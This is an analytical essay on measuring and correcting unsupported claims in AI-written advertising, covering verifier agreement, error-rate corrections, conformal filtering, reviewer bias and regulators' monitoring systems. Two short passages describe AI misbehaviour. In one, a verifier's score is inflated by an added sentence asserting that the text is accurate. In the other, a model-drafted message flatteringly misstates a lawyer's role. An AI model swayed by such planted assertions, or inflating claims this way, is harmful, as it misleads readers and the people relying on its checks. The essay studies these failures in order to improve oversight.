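MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of Reddit Answers' claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Reddit Answers would have looked more than twice as unreliable in a report based on MiniCheck alone as in one based on GPT-4o mini alone.

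From these figures, the two verifiers gave the same final verdict on 77.6% of the claims. That sounds fairly good, but two verifiers that both pass most claims will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.288 \times 0.110 + 0.712 \times 0.890 = 0.665$. Kappa is then $(0.776 - 0.665)/(1 - 0.665)$, or about 0.33, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

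Agreement depended heavily on the evidence. Goyal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for the quoted comments but only 0.09, hardly better than chance, for comments that the answer had not shown. The answer had used the quoted comments, while the others were merely similar to the claim. This is another reason to give a verifier the right entry in a product record instead of a lot of related material.

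The researchers treat the 8.7% as a conservative sign that some claims lack support, and they don't try to estimate the true rate. The true rate could be below 8.7%, since both verifiers could reject the same sound claim if it paraphrases its source heavily. The comparison between subjects seems more dependable. Finance claims had the highest unsupported rate with both verifiers, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

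A seller can best use two verifiers to sort claims. Claims that both pass can get a light check, claims that both reject can go back for rewriting, and a person can review those on which they disagree. At the rates from Reddit Answers, that person would have to review 22.4% of the claims, though newer verifiers may agree more often.

### How far the results carry over to persuasive text

The 11 collections in LLM-AggreFact consist mostly of summaries and answers. They cover news articles, interviews, meetings, Wikipedia citations, search engines' answers and steps in a model's reasoning. None is a collection of advertisements, campaign statements or fundraising appeals, so a score of 79.5% does not estimate how well a verifier handles such text.

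Product advertising should be easier to check in some ways. The source is usually short, and GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. A seller can also improve the source by adding definitions and conditions, which nobody can do for a news article.

Persuasive wording probably makes claims harder to verify. GauntletScore passed only 65% of the supported claims in AggreFact-XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries that paraphrase heavily, as advertisements do. In a sample of its errors on Wikipedia claims, it often rejected a fair paraphrase or refused to confirm a claim because of a trivial missing detail. A verifier this strict might reject "Ready for a light shower" because the source record mentions only splashes, and a copywriter who sees enough of these false alarms will start to ignore correct warnings too.

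There is little evidence from advertising itself. The checker for 15-second video scripts had encouraging results, but they cover only the company's own system and kinds of product. In the study of property listings, the model and the human annotators often disagreed about subjective features. Verifiers may therefore do quite well on claims with a definite answer but badly on the vaguer claims common in sales copy.

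Hobbs and Hinson also give an example from their own marketing. A model drafted a message to a lawyer that credited him with an appeal court decision. He had written about the case but never argued it. The message read naturally and went out unchecked, and GauntletScore flagged the error only later. This mistake is typical of persuasive text because it turns a real connection into a more flattering one, but one caught error doesn't show what a verifier misses.

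Political text poses an added problem because verifiers may already have learned something about the subject in training. That knowledge is a poor substitute for a source. According to Stanford, models that relied on it alone all performed poorly in the test on PolitiFact's ratings.

### Numbers, superlatives and qualifiers

LLM-AggreFact gives scores by collection, not by type of claim, so it can't show how well a verifier handles "up to", "any" or "the longest", which many advertising verdicts depend on.

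Evidence on checking numbers is limited. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source and can reject the claim if they differ. Judged against human labels, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections were false alarms. Ordinary documents contain many numbers, and writers round them or express them differently. The rule should work better on a product record, where a program can identify which figure is the battery life and what unit it is in. Still, a seller who adds such a rule should count its false alarms before trusting it.

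The evidence on qualifiers is more indirect. Ramprasad and Wallace found that rephrasing a sentence with "not", without changing its meaning, often lowered MiniCheck's scores. Advertisements often state a product's limits this way, as in "not suitable for swimming", so a verifier with this weakness would give the honest version of a claim a lower score.

None of these studies tested superlatives separately. A seller can make up for this by testing a verifier on a small set of claims written from its own records. For the headphones, the set could include "up to 30 hours", "at least 30 hours", "30 hours with noise cancelling on" and "the longest battery life in its class". The seller can easily work out the right verdicts in advance. A verifier that accepts "at least 30 hours" isn't ready to check advertisements.

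### Confident wording and a judge's own model family

A language model used as a verifier could be swayed by an advertisement's confident tone. The closest evidence comes from Ramprasad and Wallace, who added a sentence stating that the text was accurate. A verifier called AlignScore gave a claim about the PlayStation 4's UK release date a score of 0.33, which rose to 0.76 when they added that the summary entails the information in the document. GPT-4o mini was much less sensitive to such additions.

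That experiment didn't compare cautious and confident versions of the same claim, so it doesn't show how verifiers handle phrases like "proven to last 30 hours" or "without question the best". Such a comparison would need care in advertising, because a confident word can change what the source has to support. For example, "proven" implies a test, so a verifier is right to reject the claim if the source doesn't mention one.

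Language models may also be lenient towards text written by models from their own family. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for answers based on a supplied document, combines scores from several judge models for this reason, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The precaution is sensible, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is when a model checks single claims against a product record. A strict question about one short claim probably leaves less room for favouritism than an overall rating of a long answer does.

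A seller who uses one company's model to write advertisements can use another company's model to check them. This helps catch errors that similarly trained models share. If the writing model wrongly states that IPX4 headphones can survive heavy rain, a checking model with much the same training may well miss the error.

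## Turning verdicts into an error rate

When a seller runs a verifier over a year's advertisements, the share of claims it flags can easily be three times the true error rate.

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are unsupported, meaning either contradicted or not found. The verifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
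| Unsupported | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Supported | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The verifier flags 6.7% of the claims, and only about 27% of its flags (180 of 670) are correct. There are 49 supported claims for every unsupported one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

This hypothetical verifier is also better than the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact. A verifier with GauntletScore's average accuracies on that test would flag 19% of claims, and only 8% of those flags would be correct.

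### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Doctors have the same problem when they screen many healthy people for a rare disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The correction uses two measures of the verifier's accuracy. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of unsupported claims the verifier catches, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of supported claims it passes.

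If $\pi$ is the true rate of unsupported claims, the apparent rate $p$ is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

$$p = \pi \, Se + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp)$$

Collecting the terms with $\pi$ gives $p = \pi(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$, and so

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the 10,000 claims, this is $(0.067 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.017/0.85$, which is the original 2%.

The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 0 for a verifier that flags supported and unsupported claims equally often. No formula can recover the true rate from such a verifier's flags, because they contain no information about it.

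A low flag rate can be as misleading as a high one. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If a verifier with a sensitivity of 20% raised no false alarms and flagged 1% of claims, the true error rate would be 5%. If it flagged nothing, the formula would give zero, but the seller would still need people to check some of the claims before trusting that result.

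### How many labels the correction needs

The seller doesn't know the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, and has to estimate them from claims that people have labelled. When unsupported claims are rare, small errors in the specificity matter a great deal:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate when 6.7% of claims are flagged |
|---|---|
| 93% | below zero |
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 4.3% |

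Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Changing it from 80% to 100% only moves the result from 2.3% to 1.8%.

Impossible negative rates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) studied how often language models recommend products, films and businesses that aren't in a given catalogue. For the film catalogue, Ravikumar had to estimate one of the two accuracies from only three labelled examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar therefore kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

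Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the margin of error. If the verifier checks $n$ claims, and people label $m_u$ unsupported and $m_s$ supported claims to measure its accuracy, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2 \frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s} + \pi^2 \frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_u}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

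With 100 labels of each kind, the 95% margin for the example is about five percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from 0% to 7%. Almost all of this margin comes from the specificity term. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten claims of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Here, their rule means labelling about ten supported claims for every unsupported one, which reduces the margin to 3.7 points with the same 200 labels.

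In one example, Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. That is precise enough to be useful for a model that is right half the time, but not for a seller who wants to know whether 1% or 3% of claims are unsupported. In the same example, a margin of plus or minus one point would take about 3,800 labels.

People could reach the same margin without a verifier by checking about 750 randomly chosen claims. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected verifier has to be very accurate to improve on human checking, and that its advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven language models they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough, though a model was on an easier set.

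A seller who only wants an error rate may therefore do better to have a careful person check a random sample. The verifier is still useful for finding the unsupported claims. Checking the 670 claims it flags would find 180 of the 200 unsupported ones, while checking 750 claims at random would find about 15.

### Combining people and machine verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use a small sample of claims checked by people. It measures how much the verifier's flag rate on the sample differs from the error rate people find there, then subtracts that difference from the verifier's flag rate for all the claims. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity.

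Suppose people check 500 further claims, chosen at random from the same advertisements, and find 10 unsupported (2.0%). The verifier flags 34 of the 500 (6.8%), so its rate is 4.8 points too high. Subtracting this from the 6.7% for the large set gives an estimated error rate of 1.9%.

In symbols, let $\bar h$ be the rate people find in the sample, $\bar v$ the verifier's flag rate in that sample, and $p$ its flag rate in the large set. The estimate is

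$$\hat\pi = \bar h + \lambda (p - \bar v)$$

The calculation above uses $\lambda = 1$. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the verifier less influence, and $\lambda = 0$ gives it none. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the verifier is biased. The choice of $\lambda$ affects only the margin of error.

The variance formulas that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* give these 95% margins for the example:

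| Method, with 500 human labels | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.3 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | ±2.0 |
| People alone | ±1.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ (about 0.25) | ±1.1 |

Even with the best $\lambda$, the 10,000 machine verdicts help only as much as about 140 extra human labels would. A verifier that wrongly flagged 1% of supported claims instead of 5% would help more. The best margin would then be 0.8 points, and people alone would have to check about 1,100 claims to match it.

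Treating the verdicts as human labels would give a much narrower margin around the wrong number. In the real-data applications in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals that ignored the machine's errors missed the true value every time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who make the same mistake when planning a study will choose samples that are too small.

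### When old labels stop working

Labels are expensive, so a seller will want to reuse them. If a new copywriting model raises the true rate from 2% to 6% while the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the flag rate rises to 10.1%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 6%, but prediction-powered inference with the old sample gives about 5.3% with $\lambda = 1$ and only 2.8% with $\lambda = 0.25$. The estimate with $\lambda = 0.25$ has the smallest margin of error, but it reflects little of the increase because it relies most on the old labels.

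Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan-Gladen when the true rate may have changed. But this method assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on old and new text, and a new writing style could easily change that. If still only 2% of the claims in the new model's advertisements are unsupported, but the paraphrases are looser, the verifier might wrongly flag 8% of the supported claims. The old correction would then give an error rate of 5.5%.

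*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and one was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. A language model judge's uncorrected verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing the better model's answers, and the correction amplified the resulting error.

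With separate labels for each model, Rogan-Gladen gave an interval too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 15 points. Anyone comparing two copywriting models, or one model before and after training as El and Zou did, should therefore label some text from each and report the verifier's accuracy on each separately. If that accuracy is low or differs greatly between the two, they should make a weaker claim rather than look for a better formula.

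### Claims, texts and serious faults

An error rate also depends on what it counts. It could be the share of claims that are unsupported, the share of texts with any unsupported claim, or the share of texts with at least one serious fault.

These can be very different. Suppose a fundraising appeal makes 25 claims, each of which is 98% likely to be sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole appeal is sound is

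$$0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$$

A 2% error rate per claim means that about 40% of the appeals contain an error. At the same rate, about 8% of headphone advertisements with four claims would contain one.

Errors in real text are often not independent, because a model that misreads one line of a briefing may repeat the mistake throughout the appeal. The average is half an unsupported claim per appeal however the errors are distributed, but the share of fully sound appeals could be as low as 50%, if no appeal has more than one error, or as high as 98%, if all the errors fall in a few appeals that are wrong in every claim. A seller should count the affected texts directly instead of calculating their number from the claim rate.

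Dependence also affects the margin of error, because 25 claims from one appeal contain less information than 25 claims from different appeals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to a comparison of scientific reviews and accounts for dependence by resampling whole papers rather than single items to calculate its intervals. A checker could resample whole advertisements in the same way.

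OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how the unit can change a comparison. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives two error rates for each of four models, all now old:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

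o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when measured by claims but slightly worse when measured by responses. These differences are small enough to be noise. The gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is too large to be noise, and it is much larger by responses than by claims.

The verifier's accuracy must be measured on the same unit as the error rate, either single claims or whole texts. If its errors are independent, a verifier that passes 95% of supported claims will pass every claim in only about 28% of fully sound appeals with 25 claims. Stopping every text with a flagged claim would therefore stop nearly three-quarters of these sound appeals. Using the 95% figure to correct a per-text error rate would give a badly wrong answer.

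The share of texts with a serious fault is usually the most useful figure for deciding whether to publish, because readers see whole texts and some errors hardly matter. The claim-level error rate is better for testing whether a new prompt or model has helped, because it uses more of the data.

### Weighting by severity

Someone has to decide which faults are serious, preferably before seeing the results. A seller could start with the subjects the FTC presumes to be material, such as safety and cost. A charity might add any claim about how it spends donations.

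One way to use these judgements is to give each claim a weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025), a system for evaluating long answers, calculates a weighted form of factual precision. If $w_i$ is the weight of claim $i$, and $s_i$ is again 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a charity's appeal makes 25 claims. The 24 about its history, offices and staff are correct, but the claim that every pound goes to families is false. The appeal's factual precision is 24/25, or 96%. If the false claim has a weight of 10 and the others 1 each, the score falls to 24/34, or 71%.

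That is more sensible, but the score now depends on the choice of 10. Ranking the claims doesn't determine their weights either. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tries weights that decrease steadily down the ranking, but leaves them out of its main measures because a claim is often no more important than the one ranked below it.

The bigger problem is that weights reduce the effect of padding without removing it. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* shows that when an answer gets the key information wrong, adding correct minor details raises its unweighted score. If the charity's appeal adds 50 such details, even its weighted score rises from 71% to 88%, although donors still read the same falsehood about their money.

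A decisive false claim should therefore stop publication, whatever the average score. Weighted scores are more useful for comparing drafts or models once every text with a serious fault has gone back for correction.

### Setting a threshold with conformal filtering

The corrections above estimate how many errors a set of texts contains. Conformal filtering tries to keep errors below a chosen level by deleting the claims that the verifier is least sure about. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method for language models. It needs a verifier that gives each claim a score, and a calibration set of texts whose claims people have labelled:

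1. For each calibration text, find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is supported, and stays so at any higher threshold.
2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. With $n$ calibration texts and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, choose the threshold at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. In each new text, delete every claim that scores below that threshold.

Suppose a text has supported claims scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and an unsupported claim scored 0.6. Its threshold has to be just above 0.6, so the filter also deletes the supported claim that scored 0.5.

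If the new texts resemble the calibration set, the chance that all the remaining claims in a text are supported is at least $1 - \alpha$. Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers, with 50 labelled examples from each of three sets of tasks. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims from about 25% to 80% and kept roughly half of the claims.

This guarantee applies to whole texts, whereas *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. With a 5% error rate among the kept claims, most 25-claim texts would still contain at least one error if the errors were independent.

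Rehman and Yeh (September 2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on questions from three collections, using a system that searched for documents in up to three steps. Two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and collection. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%.

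But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and it left between 49% and 90% of the answers completely empty. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. The results for GPT-4o mini on two of the collections show how much this matters:

| Collection | Target | Answers with any claims left | Fully supported among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
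| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

The stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it mostly just removed answers. The scores measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved documents, which is a poor guide to whether the documents support it. For example, "The battery lasts 40 hours" is very similar to a record that lists 30 hours, even though the record contradicts it.

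The small calibration sets also made the filter stricter. Each had 30 questions, so the position for a 95% target was $31 \times 0.95 = 29.45$, rounded up to 30. The filter therefore had to use the highest threshold that any of the 30 answers needed, and one difficult answer could leave most of the others empty. With fewer than 19 calibration texts, the method can meet a 95% target only by deleting everything.

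The guarantee also depends on new texts resembling the calibration set. More exactly, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, broke this assumption in two ways. When they calibrated the filter on GPT-4's claims and used it on another model's, the share of fully supported answers sometimes fell below the target. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

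A seller who calibrates on last year's headphone advertisements therefore has no guarantee for a new copywriting model or for vitamin advertisements. Even when the calibration set includes both products, the basic guarantee is an average that may not hold for each topic, as Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. A filter could meet a 95% target overall with 99% for headphones and 91% for vitamins, where errors are more dangerous. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) enforces the target separately for each group, which requires enough labelled texts from every group.

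Deleting claims can also make an advertisement more misleading. Suppose the corrected headphone advertisement says "30 hours of battery" and "20 hours with noise cancelling on". If the second claim scores just below the threshold, the filter removes it and keeps the first. The text then counts as a success, even though its battery claim is as misleading as it was before the correction.

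## Correcting flagged text and the part played by human reviewers

Conformal filtering can only delete claims. An editor can also rewrite the faulty words, have a model write a new line, or send the line to someone who can look for the missing facts. After any of these, a person or a program has to check the text again.

### Choosing a correction

The type of problem usually suggests what to try first. If the source contradicts a claim, it normally contains the right fact, and the new wording can use it. If the source has nothing on the subject, a rewrite has nothing to draw on, so the seller has to ask somebody or drop the claim. For the headphone advertisement, with "Folds flat" added, the corrections might be:

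| Flagged line | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for any weather | the record says "splashes only" | "Resists splashes" |
| Folds flat | no entry in the record | ask the designer, and delete the line if nobody can confirm it |
| 30 hours of battery | missing condition | "30 hours of battery, 20 with noise cancelling on" |

The safest correction changes as little as possible. In the video advertising system that Agarwaal and colleagues describe, when a problem in the narration is confirmed, the system opens an editing tool for that line alone. The editor can correct the unsupported words to match the listing or have a language model rewrite the whole line. The system then records the new line, fits it into the old one's time slot and leaves every other line unchanged.

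The same claim can appear in more than one place. In the suitcase advertisement, a caption read "Unbreakable Resilience", so correcting only the narration would have left the exaggeration on screen. The edited advertisement therefore goes back for a complete review.

### Rewriting and rechecking

The same system can also correct scripts automatically before it records the narration. The checker compares a script with the listing, the stored facts and the photo text, and a language model then rewrites only the lines that the checker quoted as problems. The checker runs again on the revised script, and if it still finds a problem, the language model tries one more time.

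Agarwaal and colleagues tried this on the scripts of 410 earlier advertisements. The checker flagged 134 scripts and cleared 129 of them (96%) after rewriting. Because the same checker had both flagged the scripts and assessed the rewrites, two annotators read the 129 cleared scripts without seeing its output. They found 78% of them clean. An adjudicator settled the rest, leaving seven scripts with a defect that the checker had missed.

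Seven in 129 is about 5%, which is a good result for a process that runs without supervision, but the true rate may be higher. The adjudicator sided with the checker on most of the disputed scripts, and a stricter adjudicator might have counted more defects. The researchers also didn't mix in scripts with known defects to test how many the annotators would notice. The test covered only scripts that the checker had flagged, so it doesn't measure errors in the other 276.

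The evidence that reading the listing photos helps has a similar weakness. Four raters, who gave 200 ratings on 155 advertisements, judged the checker's decisions right in 94% of cases with the photo text and 50% without it, but they could see what both versions had decided. Although a gap that large probably reflects a real improvement, the script checker had no labels from people who hadn't seen its output, so nobody knows its true rates of misses and false alarms.

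Repeated rewriting can also make text say less than its source supports. For example, the corrected script for the earbuds kept the listing's claim about noise on calls but left out the one about background noise in general. The corrected line is safe, but a seller might reasonably want the omitted claim restored. A checker that looks only for unsupported claims will not flag such omissions.

### Replacing whole lines

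Some systems discard the flagged line and generate another. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Amazon built to write search advertisements. It takes a keyword that shoppers type into a search engine, looks up matching products and writes headlines and descriptions from their product pages. A second model scores each headline's relevance to the keyword from 0 to 5, and the system replaces any headline that scores below 4. About a quarter of the raw copy scored below 4.

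Replacement suits headlines because they are short and easy to generate. But a new headline can contain new errors, so it needs the same full check as the old one.

Shortening the text can also undo a correction. The headlines had to be under 30 characters, and the model rarely managed this on its first attempt, so the system generated twice as many as it needed and had the model condense them. The corrected battery line for the headphones has 48 characters, and the obvious words to cut are those about noise cancelling. The last check should therefore cover the exact text readers will see.

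When the same fault keeps returning, fixing its cause makes more sense than correcting the texts one by one. An early version of Amazon's system wrote about ice hockey for the keyword "Stanley Cup", although shoppers wanted a popular brand of drinking cup. Its search step had confused the two. Human reviewers rejected 15% of the copy from that version. The researchers then switched to the products on the shop's own results page for each keyword, and the rejection rate in the next, larger test was 2.79%. They had also made other changes by then, but a rewriting step seems unlikely to have helped as much.

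### What reviewers mark when they can see the findings

Agarwaal and colleagues also studied five of the company's reviewers, who went through 120 advertisements with the automated findings on screen. The reviewers had to vote on every finding, and a thumbs up copied that finding into the reviewer's own answer.

The reviewers often disagreed about scripts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people), was 0.26 on script problems, compared with 0.80 on which scenes to replace. Even 0.26 may overstate their agreement, because they were all looking at the same findings.

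In 60 of the 88 reviews where reviewers marked a script problem, the checker had found nothing wrong. The company asks about the script in every review. If it had asked only when the checker flagged something, it would have skipped the question in all 60. Some of the objections were probably matters of taste, since awkward phrasing counted as a script problem, but the result is still a good reason to have people read scripts that have passed.

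Of the checker's script findings, 94% were accepted by a majority of reviewers. A small comparison suggests that this figure may reflect the influence of seeing the findings rather than the checker's precision. One reviewer went through 60 of the advertisements twice, about two weeks apart, first with the findings visible and then with them hidden. The checker had flagged seven lines in these scripts. The reviewer marked all seven when the findings were visible and only one when they were hidden. Another reviewer, who worked only with the findings hidden, marked none of the seven. Without the findings, the two reviewers agreed about script problems no more often than chance would predict.

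Seven lines are too few for a firm conclusion, but the product images received far more flags and show the same pattern. The reviewer who saw the advertisements twice marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the findings were visible and 19% when they were hidden. The visible findings may have helped that reviewer notice real faults or led them to accept false ones. These effects can't be separated because the scenes had no blind labels.

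Three reviewers who accept the same finding from a checker have not made three independent judgements. All three reviewers of the suitcase advertisement marked the word "unbreakable" by accepting the checker's finding. They were right, but all three could have accepted a false alarm in the same way.

A company could get more independent opinions by having reviewers read the script and record their objections before they see the findings. This takes longer, but at $20 an hour, reviewing a whole advertisement cost only about $1.40 with the findings visible and $1.00 with them hidden. For about $1 more per advertisement, a second person could review it without the findings. The company could also include a few scripts with known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

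### When people are the standard

Amazon's study has far more human labels. Reviewers accepted or rejected each of 150,000 pieces of advertising copy for 10,000 keywords, and a language model and simple rules together judged the same copy. The rules, for example, banned words such as "sale" and "discounts". Liu and colleagues report that the automated verdict matched the human one in 89.57% of cases.

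But people accepted 97.21% of the copy, so a program that accepted everything would have matched them more often. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

| | Automated check rejected | Automated check passed |
|---|---|---|
| People rejected | 1,890 | 2,295 |
| People accepted | 13,350 | 132,465 |

The automated check passed 55% of the copy that people rejected, and only about one in eight of its rejections matched a human rejection. With stricter thresholds, it caught about 65% of the copy that people had rejected, but it rejected more than a third of all the copy, nearly all of which people had accepted.

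Only 14% of these rejections, or about 580 pieces of copy, were for overclaiming. Nearly half were for irrelevance and 22% were for being too specific. The language model scored the copy on relevance and on how general it was, but did not score overclaiming separately, so the study is weak evidence of how well a model catches exaggeration.

Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the human labels and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. They put the overall error rate at 3.71% and concluded that the labels are trustworthy. That is fair for acceptances, but reviewers accepted nearly everything, so even a 3% error rate adds up. If the sample is representative, they wrongly accepted about 4,400 pieces of copy and correctly rejected only about 3,000, which means they missed more than half of the bad copy. Up to a third of the automated check's apparent false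 alarms could therefore be correct.

People were more clearly useful for deciding how strict the check should be. The researchers had a stronger model compare the automated verdicts with human ones and propose new instructions and thresholds. On test data, the model's thresholds gave 52% accuracy, compared with 67% to 71% for thresholds that experts suggested. The model could propose sensible criteria, but it was poor at deciding how many good advertisements to reject to stop a bad one. That is a business decision, and the model had no information about what a bad advertisement would cost.

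### The UK regulator's monitoring system

Regulators have a different task, because they see only published advertisements and have to find the few bad ones among millions. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) uses software to collect advertisements from social media, search engines and websites. According to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*, the software processed more than 60 million advertisements in 2025. Models pick out the ones that may break a rule, and the authority's experts decide whether to act. In a briefing note, the ASA adds that the experts get a weekly list explaining each suspected problem.

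The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) gives the most detail on how well this works. A language model received the UK's rules on alcohol advertising, examples from past rulings and the principles that experts apply, and used them to assess the words and pictures of nearly 6,000 online advertisements. Experts reviewed everything it flagged and a sample of what it passed. About 40% of the flags were possible breaches, and the model found about 65% of the problem advertisements, which means it missed about 22 for every 100 it flagged.

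The model did best on rules with a clear test. For example, advertisements for alcoholic drinks may not make claims about weight control, and the model correctly flagged one that used the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline". Advertisements for alcohol-free drinks must state the alcohol content prominently. About 48% of these had a possible problem, nearly always because the figure was missing or unclear.

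The model had more difficulty judging whether an advertisement implied that alcohol brings social success or is essential to a good time. People found some of these cases hard too. The experts classed about 2% of the advertisements for alcoholic drinks as borderline, needing further investigation, including some that hinted at such benefits without stating them.

A later project used a wide margin to reduce misses. UK rules restrict the use of people under 25 in alcohol and gambling advertisements. In the ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), a model flagged anyone who might be under 30, and experts then judged whether the person was, or seemed to be, under 25. Sellers could set a similar margin for claim checks by having a person review any claim that only just passes the verifier.

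Monitoring can also show whether a ruling has changed what advertisers do. After rulings against airlines in 2023 over claims such as "sustainable" and "eco-friendly", the ASA monitored about 140,000 advertisements and found five that clearly broke the rules. Even if the software missed a third of the breaches, as it did in the alcohol trial, the total would have been only about eight.

The system led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, or 23% of those published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*. But in the alcohol trial it compared advertisements with rules and had no product records. It could recognise a forbidden type of claim but couldn't distinguish an invented battery figure from a correct one, so a seller can't rely on the regulator's software to find that kind of error.

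### Drug advertising in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the promotion of prescription drugs, has published much less about its software. In September 2025 it announced that it was already using AI to find and review drug advertisements, which by law must balance benefits with risks and not create a misleading overall impression. AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* points out that the announcement gave no other details of the technology, so the technology's accuracy can't be compared with the British system's.

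FDA officials had said publicly that the agency didn't use AI for enforcement. At an industry conference in May 2026, however, officials acknowledged using it in connection with letters to companies about their promotional material, according to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). One of them said that AI introduces its own biases into this work and that having a person in charge removes only some of them. Turow, a lawyer who advises drug companies, recommends that they examine such letters for signs of unreviewed machine analysis. Her advice serves her clients, but it is sound because reviewers readily accept a finding that is already on the screen.

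Recent FDA letters show what a checker of drug advertising would have to notice. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes one about a patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys. The FDA said the brochure listed general types of cancer without specifying which patients the drug was for or which chemotherapy they had to take with it. Another letter objected to a web page for the drug Lucemyra, partly because readers had to click to expand the safety information. A program that reads only the page's text would find the warnings but not detect that they were hidden until a reader clicked.

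Companies generally don't have to submit drug advertisements to the FDA until they first publish them, as an outside commentator notes in Pharmacy Times' *How the FDA Is Using AI to Monitor Drug Advertising*. The company's own medical, legal and regulatory reviewers are therefore usually the last people who can stop a misleading claim before patients see it. Some already use AI for this review, according to a company lawyer whom Turow cites. No FDA guideline covers AI in promotion, according to a former manager in the agency's drug promotion office quoted by RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory staff.

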